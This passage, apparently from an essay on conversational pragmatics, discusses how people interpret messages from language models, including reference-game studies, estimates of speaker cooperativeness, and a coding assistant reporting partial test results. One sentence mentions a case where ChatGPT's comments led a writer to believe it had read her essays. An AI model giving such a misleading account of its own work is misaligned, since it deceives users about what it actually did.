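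The instructions also gave participants some reason to expect cooperation. Participants read that the assistant was there to help them and that "Mission Control" had given them and the assistant the same briefing, which made the briefing common ground. In the ChatGPT study, people knew only that ChatGPT had produced the messages. Together with Peña and colleagues' result, this difference suggests that people interpret a machine more generously when they see it as a partner in a shared task, but nobody has yet tested this by varying how the assistant is described in the reference game.

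Das and colleagues worried that participants would resent having to fill in the gaps. They cite a 2026 study by Peña and Cowan as evidence that effort in communication compounds between a person and an agent. But on average, participants found the task no more demanding or frustrating with the adaptive assistant. One said working things out alone felt like an accomplishment, while another complained that partial answers slowed them down.

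### What a human reference score leaves out

Most of the tests described earlier use people's answers only as a baseline for the model. People read about Alan and Barb, both human, and say what Barb meant. Their answers don't show how they would interpret the same reply from a model, and that interpretation can matter as much as how well the model chooses its words.

Suppose the coding assistant that writes "all" whenever all the tests pass now reports that some of them passed. Suppose also that the programmer had thought it equally likely that all or only some would pass, and believes that a careless assistant would write "some" half the time when all had passed. The formula for the red square then applies. With a $\lambda$ of 0.65, the value it gave for an adult speaker, the programmer would be 85% sure that a test had failed. With 0.18, the value it gave for ChatGPT, the programmer would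 be only 71% sure and might not check. Testing the assistant alone could not reveal this problem, because the assistant did nothing wrong.

The programmer doesn't have to believe that the assistant has a mind. Nouwen (2024) argues in conference slides that people can carry pragmatic inferences over to AI by reasoning about an idealised speaker, without assuming that the AI has beliefs. But they still have to expect the assistant to behave roughly as that speaker would.

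Expecting too much cooperation from a model is as risky as expecting too little. Amanda Guinzburg took ChatGPT's comments as evidence that it had read her essays. A model's developers therefore need to know whether people's expectations match what the model does, and they can't learn this from the model's score or a human reference score.

Reference scores also don't show how people hint to models. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) found that people rated replies as more relevant and of higher quality when a prompt had directed the model to the user's implied intent, for instance by treating "I don't know how to start this assignment" as a request for guidance. But the researchers wrote the hints themselves, so the ratings don't show whether people hint to a model as freely as they would to a friend.

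A better experiment would have the same participants interpret messages from an adult, a current language model, and a language model they believe shares their goal. It should also ask them whether each speaker could choose the clearest message and, separately, whether they expect it to. If participants guess no matter who is speaking, the results would show only that the game is hard. If they draw the inference from the adult's messages but not from the current model's, they expect less of the model than of the adult. If they then draw it when they believe the model shares their goal, they probably didn't expect the current model to cooperate. Experimenters would have to repeat the experiment every few years, because expectations of computers seem to have reversed between 2011 and 2021.
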